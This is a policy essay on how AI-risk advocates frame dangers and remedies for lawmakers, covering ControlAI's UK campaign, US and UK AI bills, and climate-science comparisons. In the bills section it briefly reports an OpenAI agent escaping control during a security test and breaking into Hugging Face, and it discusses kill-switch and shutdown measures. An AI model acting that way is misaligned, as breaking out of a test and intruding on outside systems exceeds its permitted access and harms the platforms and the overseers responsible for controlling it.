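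In Witte's terms, this parliamentarian lacked self-efficacy. The complaint was that one member could do nothing with a remedy, not that the remedy would cost too much or fail. García Martínez now raises possible next steps earlier in the conversation so that the danger doesn't seem discouraging or irrelevant. Members can sign a statement or question a minister on their own, so an advocate can give them something to do without making the eventual law any easier to pass.

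Other lawmakers doubted that governments could manage the technology at all. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) recalls some pointing out that nobody had even managed to get videos of suicides off the internet. Their doubt about response efficacy came from an earlier failure, as in Thorson and Pralle's experiment. García Martínez replies that nobody can uninvent a technology after its release, so governments should act beforehand. Another parliamentarian thought no remedy was necessary because a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks.

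These are a campaigner's recollections, so they can't show how common each reaction was. García Martínez warns that parliamentarians rarely tell visitors that a meeting wasted their time, and so treats public support for ControlAI's campaign as a more reliable sign.

### Signing a statement about extinction

The campaign asks parliamentarians to sign a short statement. It says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. Signatories call on the British government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

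The statement gives an extreme warning but asks for regulation that the government had already promised. It doesn't specify what the regulation would contain, so supporters of a reporting rule and supporters of a ban can both sign it. ControlAI later pressed for a prohibition, as parliamentarians came to understand the subject better. In December 2025 some MPs called for a prohibition in debates and newspaper articles, and in January 2026 the House of Lords debated an international moratorium.

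The first staffers and MPs to see the statement predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the other legislatures, according to an evaluation by lgonza and a co-author. About 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters when ControlAI met them later signed.

The 48.5% rate leaves out people who signed by email or before their meeting began, so the 125 signatories are not 48.5% of the people ControlAI briefed. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by then, which at that rate would have produced at most about 80 signatures. At least about 45 must have come some other way, and the evaluation attributes only 5 to 10 to emails from constituents.

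The rate also seems to have risen, as García Martínez put it at one in three in May 2025. The remedy in the statement had not changed, so it can't explain the increase. García Martínez thinks that the first supporters took the greatest risk, and that after 40 or 50 had signed, colleagues began making introductions and others found it easier to join. This fits the idea that lawmakers judge what is politically possible partly by watching each other. But García Martínez also mentions deepfake scandals and the visible pace of AI progress. The two rates also may not count the same people.

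The evaluation was written by members of Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also commented on the draft. The evaluators disclose these ties and are open about how hard it is to compare campaigns that asked for different things. Among the eight British campaigns they chose for comparison, ControlAI's recruitment was one of the fastest.

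In 2005 Friends of the Earth began campaigning for what became the world's first binding national climate law. About 64% of MPs signed a parliamentary motion in support, and the Climate Change Act became law three and a half years after the campaign began. The remedy was ambitious, but most politicians already accepted the danger. By comparison, ControlAI's signatories make up about 9% of British parliamentarians, and they have no bill of their own to vote for.

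ControlAI also had far less access to ministers than the industry did. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, official disclosures listed at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other organisations favourable to AI, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, ministers met industry almost nine times as often as everyone else combined. lgonza acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because ControlAI mostly approached backbenchers. But ministers decide which bills the government introduces, so the 125 signatures, though good evidence of public statements, are weak evidence that a law is coming.

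### Bills and proposals since 2024

Two California bills allow the closest comparison between a heavier and a lighter remedy, because state senator Scott Wiener sponsored both and Governor Gavin Newsom decided on both. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow written safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require audits or the ability to shut a model down, and it has been in force since January 2026.

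In his veto message, Newsom criticised SB 1047 partly for doing too little. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. That objection concerns response efficacy, but it can't fully explain the veto, because SB 53, which he later signed, also covers only models above a threshold of computing power and puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53's lighter burden on companies better explains why he signed it after vetoing SB 1047.

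In March 2026 the British Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled an amendment on emergency shutdown powers to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services such as energy and water. The amendment, which ControlAI had helped to draft, would have let the government give a minister the power to shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, when an AI system had compromised important networks and posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills. The government would have had to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of such an emergency, including "superintelligent AI". Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the official record of the Commons debate on 16 June, contains the amendment's full text.

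Sobel's (2026) amendment, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, had eleven co-sponsors: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and one independent. It evidently failed, because by September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones was proposing similar powers in the House of Lords, which he called a "vital safety net" against a runaway system (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*).

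In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had gone out of control during an internal security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days later, US Representatives Ted Lieu, the Democrat who had signed the one-sentence warning in 2023, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. The trigger is what the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026).

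The bill would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members arrive in January.

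The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, deals with risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. As introduced, it would also stop states from adding obligations in those areas. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws, but no revised text had followed by the end of the month. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

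Employees and executives of AI companies have asked for more. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published five days after Lieu's bill, more than 1,100 employees asked the US government to back an international effort to create tools for slowing automated AI development. The March 2023 letter had called on AI labs to pause at once, but these employees did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their request partly answers the objection that nobody could verify a pause, since the means of verifying one would be created first.

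In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, with support from Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Altman, who had criticised the 2023 letter. In November Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out legislation that would require companies to assess risks, accept outside testing and host independent evaluators. The government could block a dangerous training run, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

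Sacks treats the remedy as evidence of Amodei's motives. That can be reasonable, because large companies can afford compliance staff that small rivals cannot. It is less convincing for the waiting period, which would mostly delay companies that already have the strongest models, including Anthropic. Even if Sacks is right about Amodei's motives, that does not show how large the danger is.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out the latest proposal, Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries. Its four aims are human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI does good. Business Quarter's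 *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) gives November 2027 as the target date for an agreement.

### Whether cheaper remedies moved further

| Remedy | Who would bear the burden | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Makers of the costliest models: protocols, audits, shutdown ability | Legislature passed it; governor vetoed it |
| SB 53, California | Large developers: publication and incident reports | In force |
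| Emergency shutdown clause, UK | Data centres: equipment and drills | Commons did not adopt it; a similar proposal followed in the Lords |
| AI Kill Switch Act, US | The few largest developers | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act, US | Developers: disclosure and audits; states lose powers | Introduced; a sponsor wants to change it |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Mainly governments, which would support the new tools | Company heads later backed a slowdown; no law |
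| Amodei's plan, US | Leading developers: tests, possible delays and blocked training | A presidential adviser rejected it |
| Manchester Compact | Unclear until governments agree on details | Prime minister is seeking agreement |

The table at first appears to support the idea that cheaper remedies are more likely to be adopted. SB 53, the only measure listed that is in force, is one of the least demanding. Remedies that cost companies nothing may be even more likely to be adopted. The latest British Budget provided another £500 million for testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Taxpayers pay for this, so developers have no reason to lobby against it.

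California provides the best evidence, but more than the burden on developers changed between SB 1047 and SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their 2025 report recommended transparency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, whereas OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047. Newsom may also have wanted to sign an AI safety law after blocking one. Wiener had weakened SB 1047 before it passed, for example by dropping a new state agency, but Newsom still vetoed it. So making a remedy less burdensome doesn't always get it enacted, at least once opponents have organised.

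The British record fits the cost explanation much worse. In the same June debate, MPs voted on a very cheap remedy, a clause that would have required the government only to publish a strategy on the risks of relying on foreign technology. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that the Commons rejected it by 255 votes to 77. The clause came from the Liberal Democrats, and governments with a majority usually vote down amendments they did not write.

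In October the government tabled its own clause on AI for the same bill. Two articles seem to describe this clause, but they make it sound like different remedies. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a way to find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Smith's (2026) opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run tests and punish those that refuse. Smith also argues that regulation already delays British access to new models. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a clause can grant wide powers for a modest purpose. A lawmaker's view of the clause's drawbacks would depend on which description they read.

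If Smith is right about the powers, the government was backing a stronger remedy four months after the Commons rejected a request for a document. The bill had not become law by 30 November, so it is too early to say whether the clause will take effect. Still, on this bill, who proposed a remedy seems to have mattered more than how demanding it was.

### Incidents, sponsors and elections

Incidents are probably the most important alternative explanation. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Burnham cited a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that AI tools had apparently enabled. But most of the remedies were older than the incidents. Sobel tabled the shutdown clause four months before the Hugging Face breach. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that its sponsors published in June, also before the breach. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy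 Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported Burnham's plan for a global deal on 22 September, about two months before the attack on the department.

This is close to what Kingdon's framework predicts when an incident opens a policy window. Lieu and Moran had probably prepared much of their bill in advance, since two days is a short time to draft one with penalties of up to $20 million a day. That would help explain why the bill fits the breach so badly. Its sponsors could present it as an answer to a rogue model, and a member of each party supported it despite its exclusion for testing.

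Incidents may also change which remedies seem politically possible. After the veto of SB 1047, advocates in California offered milder measures, as expected if only low cost mattered. But in 2026 some proposals became stronger, including shutdown powers and a government veto on training runs. However, much more capable AI arrived at about the same time as the incidents and would have had the same effect.

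The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models in Britain, briefed Prime Minister Burnham in a letter, which he asked it to publish. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute found that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. The EPPM predicts that a severe threat combined with doubtful remedies will lead to avoidance or denial. Burnham did not deny the danger; he repeated the warning in public and proposed an agreement. But this is a single case, and proposing to negotiate may have been an easy way to respond to an alarming letter.

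Sponsors and elections also matter more than the table suggests. Lieu has backed warnings about AI since 2023. On 18 November House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the House. The Democrats take control of the chamber in January. The Kill Switch Act will be as costly and effective then as it was in July, but its sponsor will help set the agenda.

Lobbying affects both elections and bills. García Martínez reports that technology companies and investors planned to spend up to $200 million through two political funds in the 2026 midterm elections, mainly against politicians who might restrict AI. According to the newsletter Transformer, the industry's campaign groups did poorly and those favouring safety did well, though AI seems to have decided few races. Transformer judged strong legislation much more likely as a result, but Trump would still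 have to sign it, and his adviser's reaction to Amodei's plan suggests that getting his signature could be difficult. A member of Congress may therefore think a bill is more likely to pass the House but still unlikely to become law.

The cases are too few and too interconnected to show how much each of these causes contributed. Low cost probably helped SB 53. In Britain, the government's control of the Commons explains more than cost does. Most bills in Congress fail regardless of cost, so the Kill Switch Act's four months in committee are weak evidence of what members think of its remedy.

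### First steps or substitutes

A mild measure can prepare the way for a stronger one, as the first ozone treaty did. It can also let a government claim that it has dealt with the problem, and Britain has examples of both.

The UK government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 but gave it no power to compel companies. Three years later its staff could brief a prime minister on self-improving AI, and Burnham has asked the institute to write proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting. Such a body would be hard to create in the weeks after an accident. The AI Security Institute was at least a first step towards stronger warnings, because it gave the government its own experts to believe.

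The government promised binding regulation but has not delivered it. In September the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation. In its reply on 20 November, the government emphasised the work of existing regulators. Asked about an AI bill ten days later, Burnham indicated that countries should first agree on common principles. Business Quarter reported that there was no timetable for a bill. Burnham is also offering the institute's help to companies that want independent evaluation of their models, which is useful but leaves companies to decide whether to be evaluated.

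In the United States, two bills that put the same duties on developers could have opposite effects on later regulation, depending on whether they let states go further. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding new obligations on disclosure, audits and incident reports, so a moderate federal law would have taken the place of stricter state ones in those areas. Trahan's outline would let states exceed the federal rule. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling.

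California's reporting law, SB 53, may already be working as a first step toward stronger regulation. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to report incidents within 15 days, as SB 53 does, and would cover only systems that earn at least $500 million a year, which resembles SB 53's revenue threshold. Its $100 million threshold for training costs resembles the one in the vetoed SB 1047. These similarities may be coincidences or common drafting habits, but if Lieu and Moran borrowed the provisions, both the mild SB 53 and the failed SB 1047 made a stronger federal bill easier to write.

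In the United States, the advocacy group ControlAI asks members of Congress directly for a global prohibition on superintelligence. It declines to back policies that do not address the extinction risk, such as moratoriums on building data centres. It has briefed more than 100 members and staff since mid-2025. In Britain it began more modestly, with a promise the government had already made. Comparing the two campaigns would not isolate the effect of seeking a more modest remedy, because the legislatures also differ and the American campaign is newer.

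Pursuing an ambitious remedy can also delay an easier one, as would happen if domestic legislation waited for a G20 agreement. That agreement would need the support of the United States and China, among others, and the summit is almost a year away. Burnham acknowledged that AI may advance quickly enough to require some safeguards before then. The cyber security bill already provides a way to add requirements, though he conceded that it doesn't fully cover the risks of AI.

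## Whether offering a remedy changes what experts say

An advocate who settles for a reporting rule may also start describing the danger as one that a reporting rule could handle. Lawmakers who seem to prefer the modest remedy would then be reacting to the milder warning as well as to the remedy. Advocates can also exaggerate a danger to win support for a remedy they already wanted.

### Four distortions

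Experts can distort a warning to suit a remedy in four ways, one for each quantity that a lawmaker weighs under the cost-benefit rule: the probability of the harm (p), the loss (L), the share of the loss that the remedy averts (e) and the remedy's cost (c).

| Distortion | What the expert does | Effect on the rule | Honest choice that looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softening | Makes the danger sound smaller than they think it is, because a larger one would need a remedy nobody will adopt | Lowers p or L | Starting with the part of the danger that the listener can follow |
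| Inflation | Makes the danger sound larger than they think it is, to win support for a remedy | Raises p or L | Describing the worst case and saying how unlikely it is |
| Selection | Mentions only the dangers that have an available fix | Leaves some dangers out altogether | Speaking only about their own field, and saying so |
| Overselling | Makes the remedy sound cheaper or more effective than it is | Raises e or lowers c | Saying what the remedy would achieve under stated conditions |

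Suppose a harm would cause a loss of 1,000, and the only remedy costs 10 and averts a twentieth of the loss. An expert who thinks the harm has a 25% probability should favour the remedy, because its expected benefit is 12.5. If the expert understates the probability as 5%, lawmakers will put the expected benefit at 2.5 and reject the remedy. Overstating the remedy's effect leads to the opposite mistake. If the probability really is 5% and the expert claims that the remedy averts half the loss, lawmakers will expect a benefit of 25 and pay 10 for something worth 2.5.

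Leaving something out of a half-hour meeting isn't always a distortion, because nobody can cover everything. In *on lies and liars*, Gabriel Alfour, who campaigns for frankness about extinction risk, counts as a lie anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. That includes omissions and even accidents, which most people wouldn't call lies, but it is a good test for distortion because it depends on what listeners believe afterwards. An expert who worries more about loss of control than about AI-assisted fraud can spend a whole meeting on fraud and pass the test by saying so. If the expert lets the listener think fraud is the main worry, they fail it, even if every sentence was true.

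Experts can openly recommend a remedy without being misleading. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* describes Roger Pielke Jr.'s distinction between issue advocates, who use their scientific standing to narrow the choice of policies, and honest brokers, who lay out more options. The climate scientist James Hansen acts as an issue advocate when he argues that solving the climate crisis requires nuclear energy. Advocacy becomes misleading when scientists pretend they are only following the science, which Pielke calls stealth advocacy.

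### Cautious forecasts

Some climate forecasts are now old enough to check against what happened. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, reviewed several checks of forecasts by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 2001 the panel projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Warming mostly matched the forecasts, while Arctic summer ice shrank much faster than the models simulated. The panel's first report, in 1990, overestimated both warming and sea-level rise, but its later errors were mostly underestimates, a tendency Brysse and colleagues call "erring on the side of least drama".

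Their main explanation is that scientists value restraint, and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Fear of attack has the same effect. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman then said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

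Governments had agreed two years earlier to phase out several CFCs completely, so NASA had little reason to understate the danger to fit a feasible remedy, but it became more cautious anyway. The remedy still played some part, because a Washington Times editorial accused the scientists of preparing the ground for public policy. Experts who expect to be accused of this may understate a risk whether the remedy is easy or hard.

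The IPCC's treatment of the West Antarctic ice sheet is similar. The scientists who wrote its 2007 report knew that parts of the ice sheet were changing faster than the models predicted, but they decided not to estimate how much the ice flow might speed up. They projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. Soon afterwards, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres. Several of the IPCC scientists said they had made the best judgement they could at the time, and Brysse and colleagues accept that this may be true. The cost of cutting emissions plays no part in their account, so the case is good evidence that scientists soften warnings, but not that they do so because of the remedies.

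Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists between 2008 and 2011. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that climate scientists' best guesses "were actually worse than those in the report". This is about the closest the study comes to comparing private beliefs with public statements, and it is one person's impression of colleagues in a neighbouring field. The study also doesn't estimate how much to add to a forecast to allow for scientists' caution. Raising the 1990 forecasts for this reason would have made them less accurate.

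### Keeping a target within reach

Economists and scientists who advise governments on cutting emissions work more closely with the remedy, and critics accuse them of a different distortion. In 2010 governments adopted the goal of keeping global warming below 2°C. Oliver Geden, a policy researcher in Berlin who had worked in the planning units of two German ministries, wrote that advisers felt they had to "be pragmatic or be ignored", and he thought many chose pragmatism (*Climate advisers must maintain integrity*, 2015).

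The pragmatic advisers kept finding that the target was still within reach. They had once assumed that global emissions must peak before 2020 and that cuts of more than 3% a year were not feasible. In the IPCC's 2007 report, meeting the target required a peak by 2015. The IPCC's next report, in 2014, included pathways that met the target with higher emissions in 2030 than in 2014, as long as cuts of 6% a year followed.

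Modellers got past the old deadlines by assuming that people would later remove carbon dioxide from the air. In the most common method, farmers grow plants that absorb the gas, and power stations burn them for energy, then capture the gas and bury it. Geden noted that this would take 500 million hectares, about one and a half times the area of India, and that the capture and storage technology was unproven.

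Anderson (2015), in *Duality in climate science*, reported that the IPCC's database contained 400 scenarios with at least an even chance of keeping warming below 2°C. Of these, 344 assumed large-scale carbon removal. In the other 56, global emissions peaked around 2010, which had not happened.

Anderson, a climate researcher at the University of Manchester, then worked out what the 2°C target would require without carbon dioxide removal. The IPCC had concluded that the world could emit 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2011 and 2100 and still have a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C. Energy production had used 140 billion by the end of 2014. After setting aside 60 billion for deforestation and 150 billion for cement, Anderson had 650 billion left for energy. To stay within that, the world would have to be cutting emissions from energy by about 10% a year by 2025 and virtually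 eliminate them by 2050. The IPCC's press release had said that economic growth "would not be strongly affected".

On this account, the experts oversold the remedy for climate change, or let others do so, and made the target look easier to reach than their own results implied, but they did not play down the danger. After long contact with colleagues, Anderson had no doubt that many were "choosing to censor their own research". This is one insider's testimony, without names or figures, but anyone can check the count of scenarios.

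Some modellers think the critics misunderstand what the models are for. In an exchange with Anderson, *News and views climate-policy models debated*, Jewell (2019) argued that the models provide crucial knowledge about what drives climate change and how large the necessary transformations are. Anderson objected, in a piece reposted by MR Online, that the models assume small changes near economic equilibrium, while the target requires immediate and radical change.

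If Jewell is right, a scenario is a conditional statement, such as "if the world starts late and still wants to stay below 2°C, it will need this much carbon removal". Such a statement is honest and shows the consequences of delay. Overselling begins when somebody shortens it to "we can still stay below 2°C". Geden thought policymakers did much of the shortening, because they were delighted to hear the target was reachable and ignored the conditions.

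Another group of modellers blamed the way researchers set up scenarios. Models calculate the cheapest way to meet a target, and a target that applies only in 2100 allows high emissions now and removal later. Suppose avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide today costs $50 and removing one in sixty years will cost $200. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the future $200 counts as only about $11 today, so removal is the cheaper option in the model. Carbon Brief's *How to avoid unfair and risky climate change scenarios* proposes instead specifying when emissions reach net zero, how much carbon dioxide people emit before then, and how much they emit or remove afterwards. The modellers argued that much of what critics dislike is a "scenario design problem". That may clear the modellers of bad faith, but a design flaw that makes a target look reachable misleads readers as much as a deliberate choice would.

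Modellers had also raised doubts. In 2014, before Geden or Anderson wrote, Fuss, Canadell and colleagues questioned in *Betting on negative emissions* whether burning plants and burying the carbon dioxide released was a credible option. At least one of them, Massimo Tavoni, builds models of this kind. Another modeller, Detlef van Vuuren, co-wrote *Navigating the political* (van Beek, Oomen and colleagues, 2022), which analysed the "political calibration" of the models after governments had turned to a goal of 1.5°C.

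Experts' views of a remedy also vary by field. In a survey by Rickels (2019), scientists who simulate the Earth's oceans, land and atmosphere were much more pessimistic about the constraints on carbon removal than the modellers whose scenarios relied on it. The scenario modellers may know more about the technology, but a minister who consulted only them would have heard a more hopeful account. The choice of adviser can matter a good deal. Beck and Mahony suggest in *The politics of anticipation* that scenarios have a "world-making" power, and a government that sees carbon removal in nearly every scenario may come to count on it and put off cutting emissions.

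### Inflating a danger to sell the cure

Critics have also accused climate researchers of exaggeration. In *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Pielke and Justin Ritchie criticize researchers for continuing to use outdated scenarios, especially one with implausibly high future coal use. They consider this one of the most significant failures of scientific integrity this century. If they are right, many studies overstated future harm in the same years that the IPCC was underestimating sea-level rise. But Pielke and Ritchie accept that climate change is real and dangerous, and researchers' habits could explain the error as easily as a wish to promote a policy could.

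Asteroids offer a better test, because some of the people who discussed the danger also built weapons that might avert it. From the 1980s, a small group of astronomers argued that an asteroid could hit the Earth and destroy civilisation. They met repeatedly with scientists from the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme, to discuss ways of stopping one. In *Colliding Worlds* (2007), Felicity Mellor, who studies science communication, argued that the astronomers had described the danger through stories in which technology saves the Earth, and that these stories drew them towards military solutions despite their concerns about weapons in space.

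The weapons scientists had an obvious interest in the threat, since the Cold War was ending and their programme needed a purpose. But Mellor's evidence consists of narratives and meetings, and doesn't show that anybody overestimated how often asteroids strike. The astronomers' main proposal in the early 1990s was a telescope survey, which was the best way to find out if they were wrong. The survey found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and none of them is on course to hit the Earth in the next century, so the estimated risk fell.

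Some astronomers also resisted the weapons. Carl Sagan warned that a government able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also steer one towards it. When NASA tested a deflection in 2022, it crashed a spacecraft with no warhead into a small asteroid. The weapons laboratories' interest may well have influenced which remedies people discussed, but there is little sign that it inflated the estimate of the danger.

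García Martínez reports the same suspicion about AI among some British parliamentarians, who think technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. This resembles the charge of "regulatory capture" against Amodei's plan. ControlAI answers that scientists without such a stake give the same warning, and that some employees of AI companies were willing to forfeit millions of dollars in shares to speak out. People rarely give up that much money to promote a danger they don't believe in, so this is evidence that the employees are sincere, though they could still be wrong about the risk.

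### What AI advocates left out

Orpheus gave congressional staffers a long list of dangers in 2023 but rarely focused on loss of control, superintelligence or self-improving AI. Orpheus did not hide these, but in hindsight would probably have stressed them more. The culture among AI policy people in Washington discouraged directness, and one fairly prominent person had asked Orpheus not to approach Congress at all. Orpheus conceded that some people in AI policy would lose influence by being completely frank.

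Fear for one's reputation, as in the climate assessments, explains the emphasis on deepfakes better than a wish to fit the danger to the proposed remedy does, since Orpheus was proposing licences for advanced AI, which suit loss of control at least as well as they suit deepfakes.

A governance worker who had moved to Washington gave a clearer example of selection in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a 2023 conversation with Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong. The worker found an AI takeover hard to explain in a meeting because so many steps separated it from the recommended policies. It was tempting to mention extinction briefly and then focus on whatever was "inferentially closest and still true", usually misuse by terrorists or foreign adversaries.

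A staffer in such a meeting may hear nothing false and still get the wrong idea of what to do. Orpheus later described the standard Washington approach to a dangerous new technology as making sure the United States develops it first. That is a reasonable response to misuse by adversaries but a poor one to systems nobody can control, because the leading country might simply be the first to lose control. A lawmaker who hears only about misuse could conclude that American companies should speed up.

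The governance worker also worried that a speaker who calls for a balance between innovation and safety doesn't sound like someone who thinks everybody might die. But sounding grave can also make people take a speaker less seriously, and the worker had heard second-hand that this happened in a congressional office after someone brought up existential risk.

Habryka had more sympathy for people who find the danger hard to explain than for people who avoid the subject when asked. When a senator asked Jason Matheny, who headed the think tank RAND, how likely apocalyptic risks from AI were and how soon they might arrive, Matheny said "I don't know." Habryka thought this was evasive, but Matheny may really not have known, since experts' estimates of the probability range from almost zero to almost certain. Readers can't tell which it was from a transcript, and the same problem affects most attempts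 to detect softening from public documents.

ControlAI chose to be blunt about the danger and kept the word "extinction" in its statement, although staffers and MPs predicted that nobody would sign it. García Martínez explains that leading AI experts had used the word, and that an advocate who knows less than they do has no reason to change the experts' message. A few discouraging reactions are also too small a sample to justify changing a core message, though they can justify changing a detail. García Martínez advises against adjusting the message for different parties, because lawmakers will notice the inconsistency and stop trusting the advocate.

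ControlAI did choose what to emphasize, however. Its briefers learned not to open with "AI poses an extinction risk", because a listener is likely to demand proof when a stranger says this. Instead, they quoted the 2023 statement and showed lawmakers its list of signatories. This made the claim more believable without playing down the danger.

The group was also more flexible about the remedy than about the danger. García Martínez compares a policy to a building, whose designers should protect the load-bearing parts and compromise on a windowsill. The British statement didn't mention the prohibition that García Martínez favours. By Alfour's test, a parliamentarian who thought the statement covered the group's whole programme would have been misled about what it wanted, at least until ControlAI began to argue openly for a prohibition.

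Although ControlAI collected signatures for a statement that mentioned "extinction," a statement about "serious security risks" might have gathered more, or persuaded a minister to sign.

### The argument over strategic moderation

In October 2023 Alfour and Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI company Conjecture, published an essay called *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They criticized people who believed that the race to build ever more powerful AI should stop but publicly supported milder measures, such as AI companies' voluntary safety policies, because these seemed achievable. Alfour and Leahy called this lying and argued that it makes frank people look extreme and prevents the public from learning how worried insiders are.

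Habryka and the governance worker agreed with part of this. The worker accepted that people who don't discuss their real concerns mislead others about what they think is important, and make it harder for everyone else to be honest. But the worker thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words, because the harm came from the effect on listeners and not from an unethical intention.

Other critics objected to how the essay used quotations. Amodei had been unusually open about the chance of catastrophe, and Leahy and Alfour used his remarks to attack Anthropic's safety policy. The critics argued that if campaigners punish frank executives, others will learn to say less. Defenders of the essay replied that company heads owe the public an honest answer whatever opponents do with it. Both sides can be right, since executives can have a duty to be honest and still have an incentive to stay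 quiet.

Alfour later conceded that lying can sometimes be justified and that people can mislead without meaning to. Honest people may also repeat their group's convenient arguments, believing they worked them out themselves. This is plausible, but it makes the charge harder to refute, because the accused cannot defend themselves by showing that they are sincere.

The essay *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window* criticises people who make a weaker claim than the one they believe so that the real one will become acceptable later. One reader replied that the dispute about honesty is really a dispute about AI, since people who agree with the speaker about AI will also approve of the strategy. This is partly right. An expert who thinks a reporting rule would help a little can honestly recommend it, and a critic who calls that dishonest may just think the rule is useless. But whether an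 expert's public statement matches their beliefs is a separate question, because two people who disagree completely about AI could still agree on whether it does.

In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (February 2026), Alfour argues that most lawmakers have never heard of extinction risk from AI. If so, policy groups that worry about seeming respectable are solving the wrong problem. The signatures from ControlAI's campaign support this view, but Alfour devised the plan behind that campaign, so they are not independent evidence.

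Nearly all the evidence about AI advocates consists of such essays and recollections. People who regret being too cautious are more likely to write about it than people who think their caution worked, and few people will admit to exaggerating. A better study would ask experts anonymously how likely they think a catastrophe is and which remedy they prefer, then compare the answers with their testimony and articles. To isolate the effect of the remedy, researchers could ask a random half of the experts to propose a policy before writing a short statement of the risk. About 130 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

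### A warning with no recommendations

Governments have also tried to prevent these distortions by separating the assessment of risk from the choice of remedy. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio and backed by more than 30 countries, summarises the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. It makes no policy recommendations, so its writers have no proposal of their own to promote and no need to understate the danger to fit one.

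The IPCC group that assesses ways to cut emissions took a similar position when governments asked it to judge whether a 2°C target was adequate compared with 1.5°C. According to Geden, it left the question to them, saying that the answer depends on ethical and value judgements. Although the panel might lose influence, Geden approved because politicians would no longer be able to justify an agreement by claiming that science demanded it.

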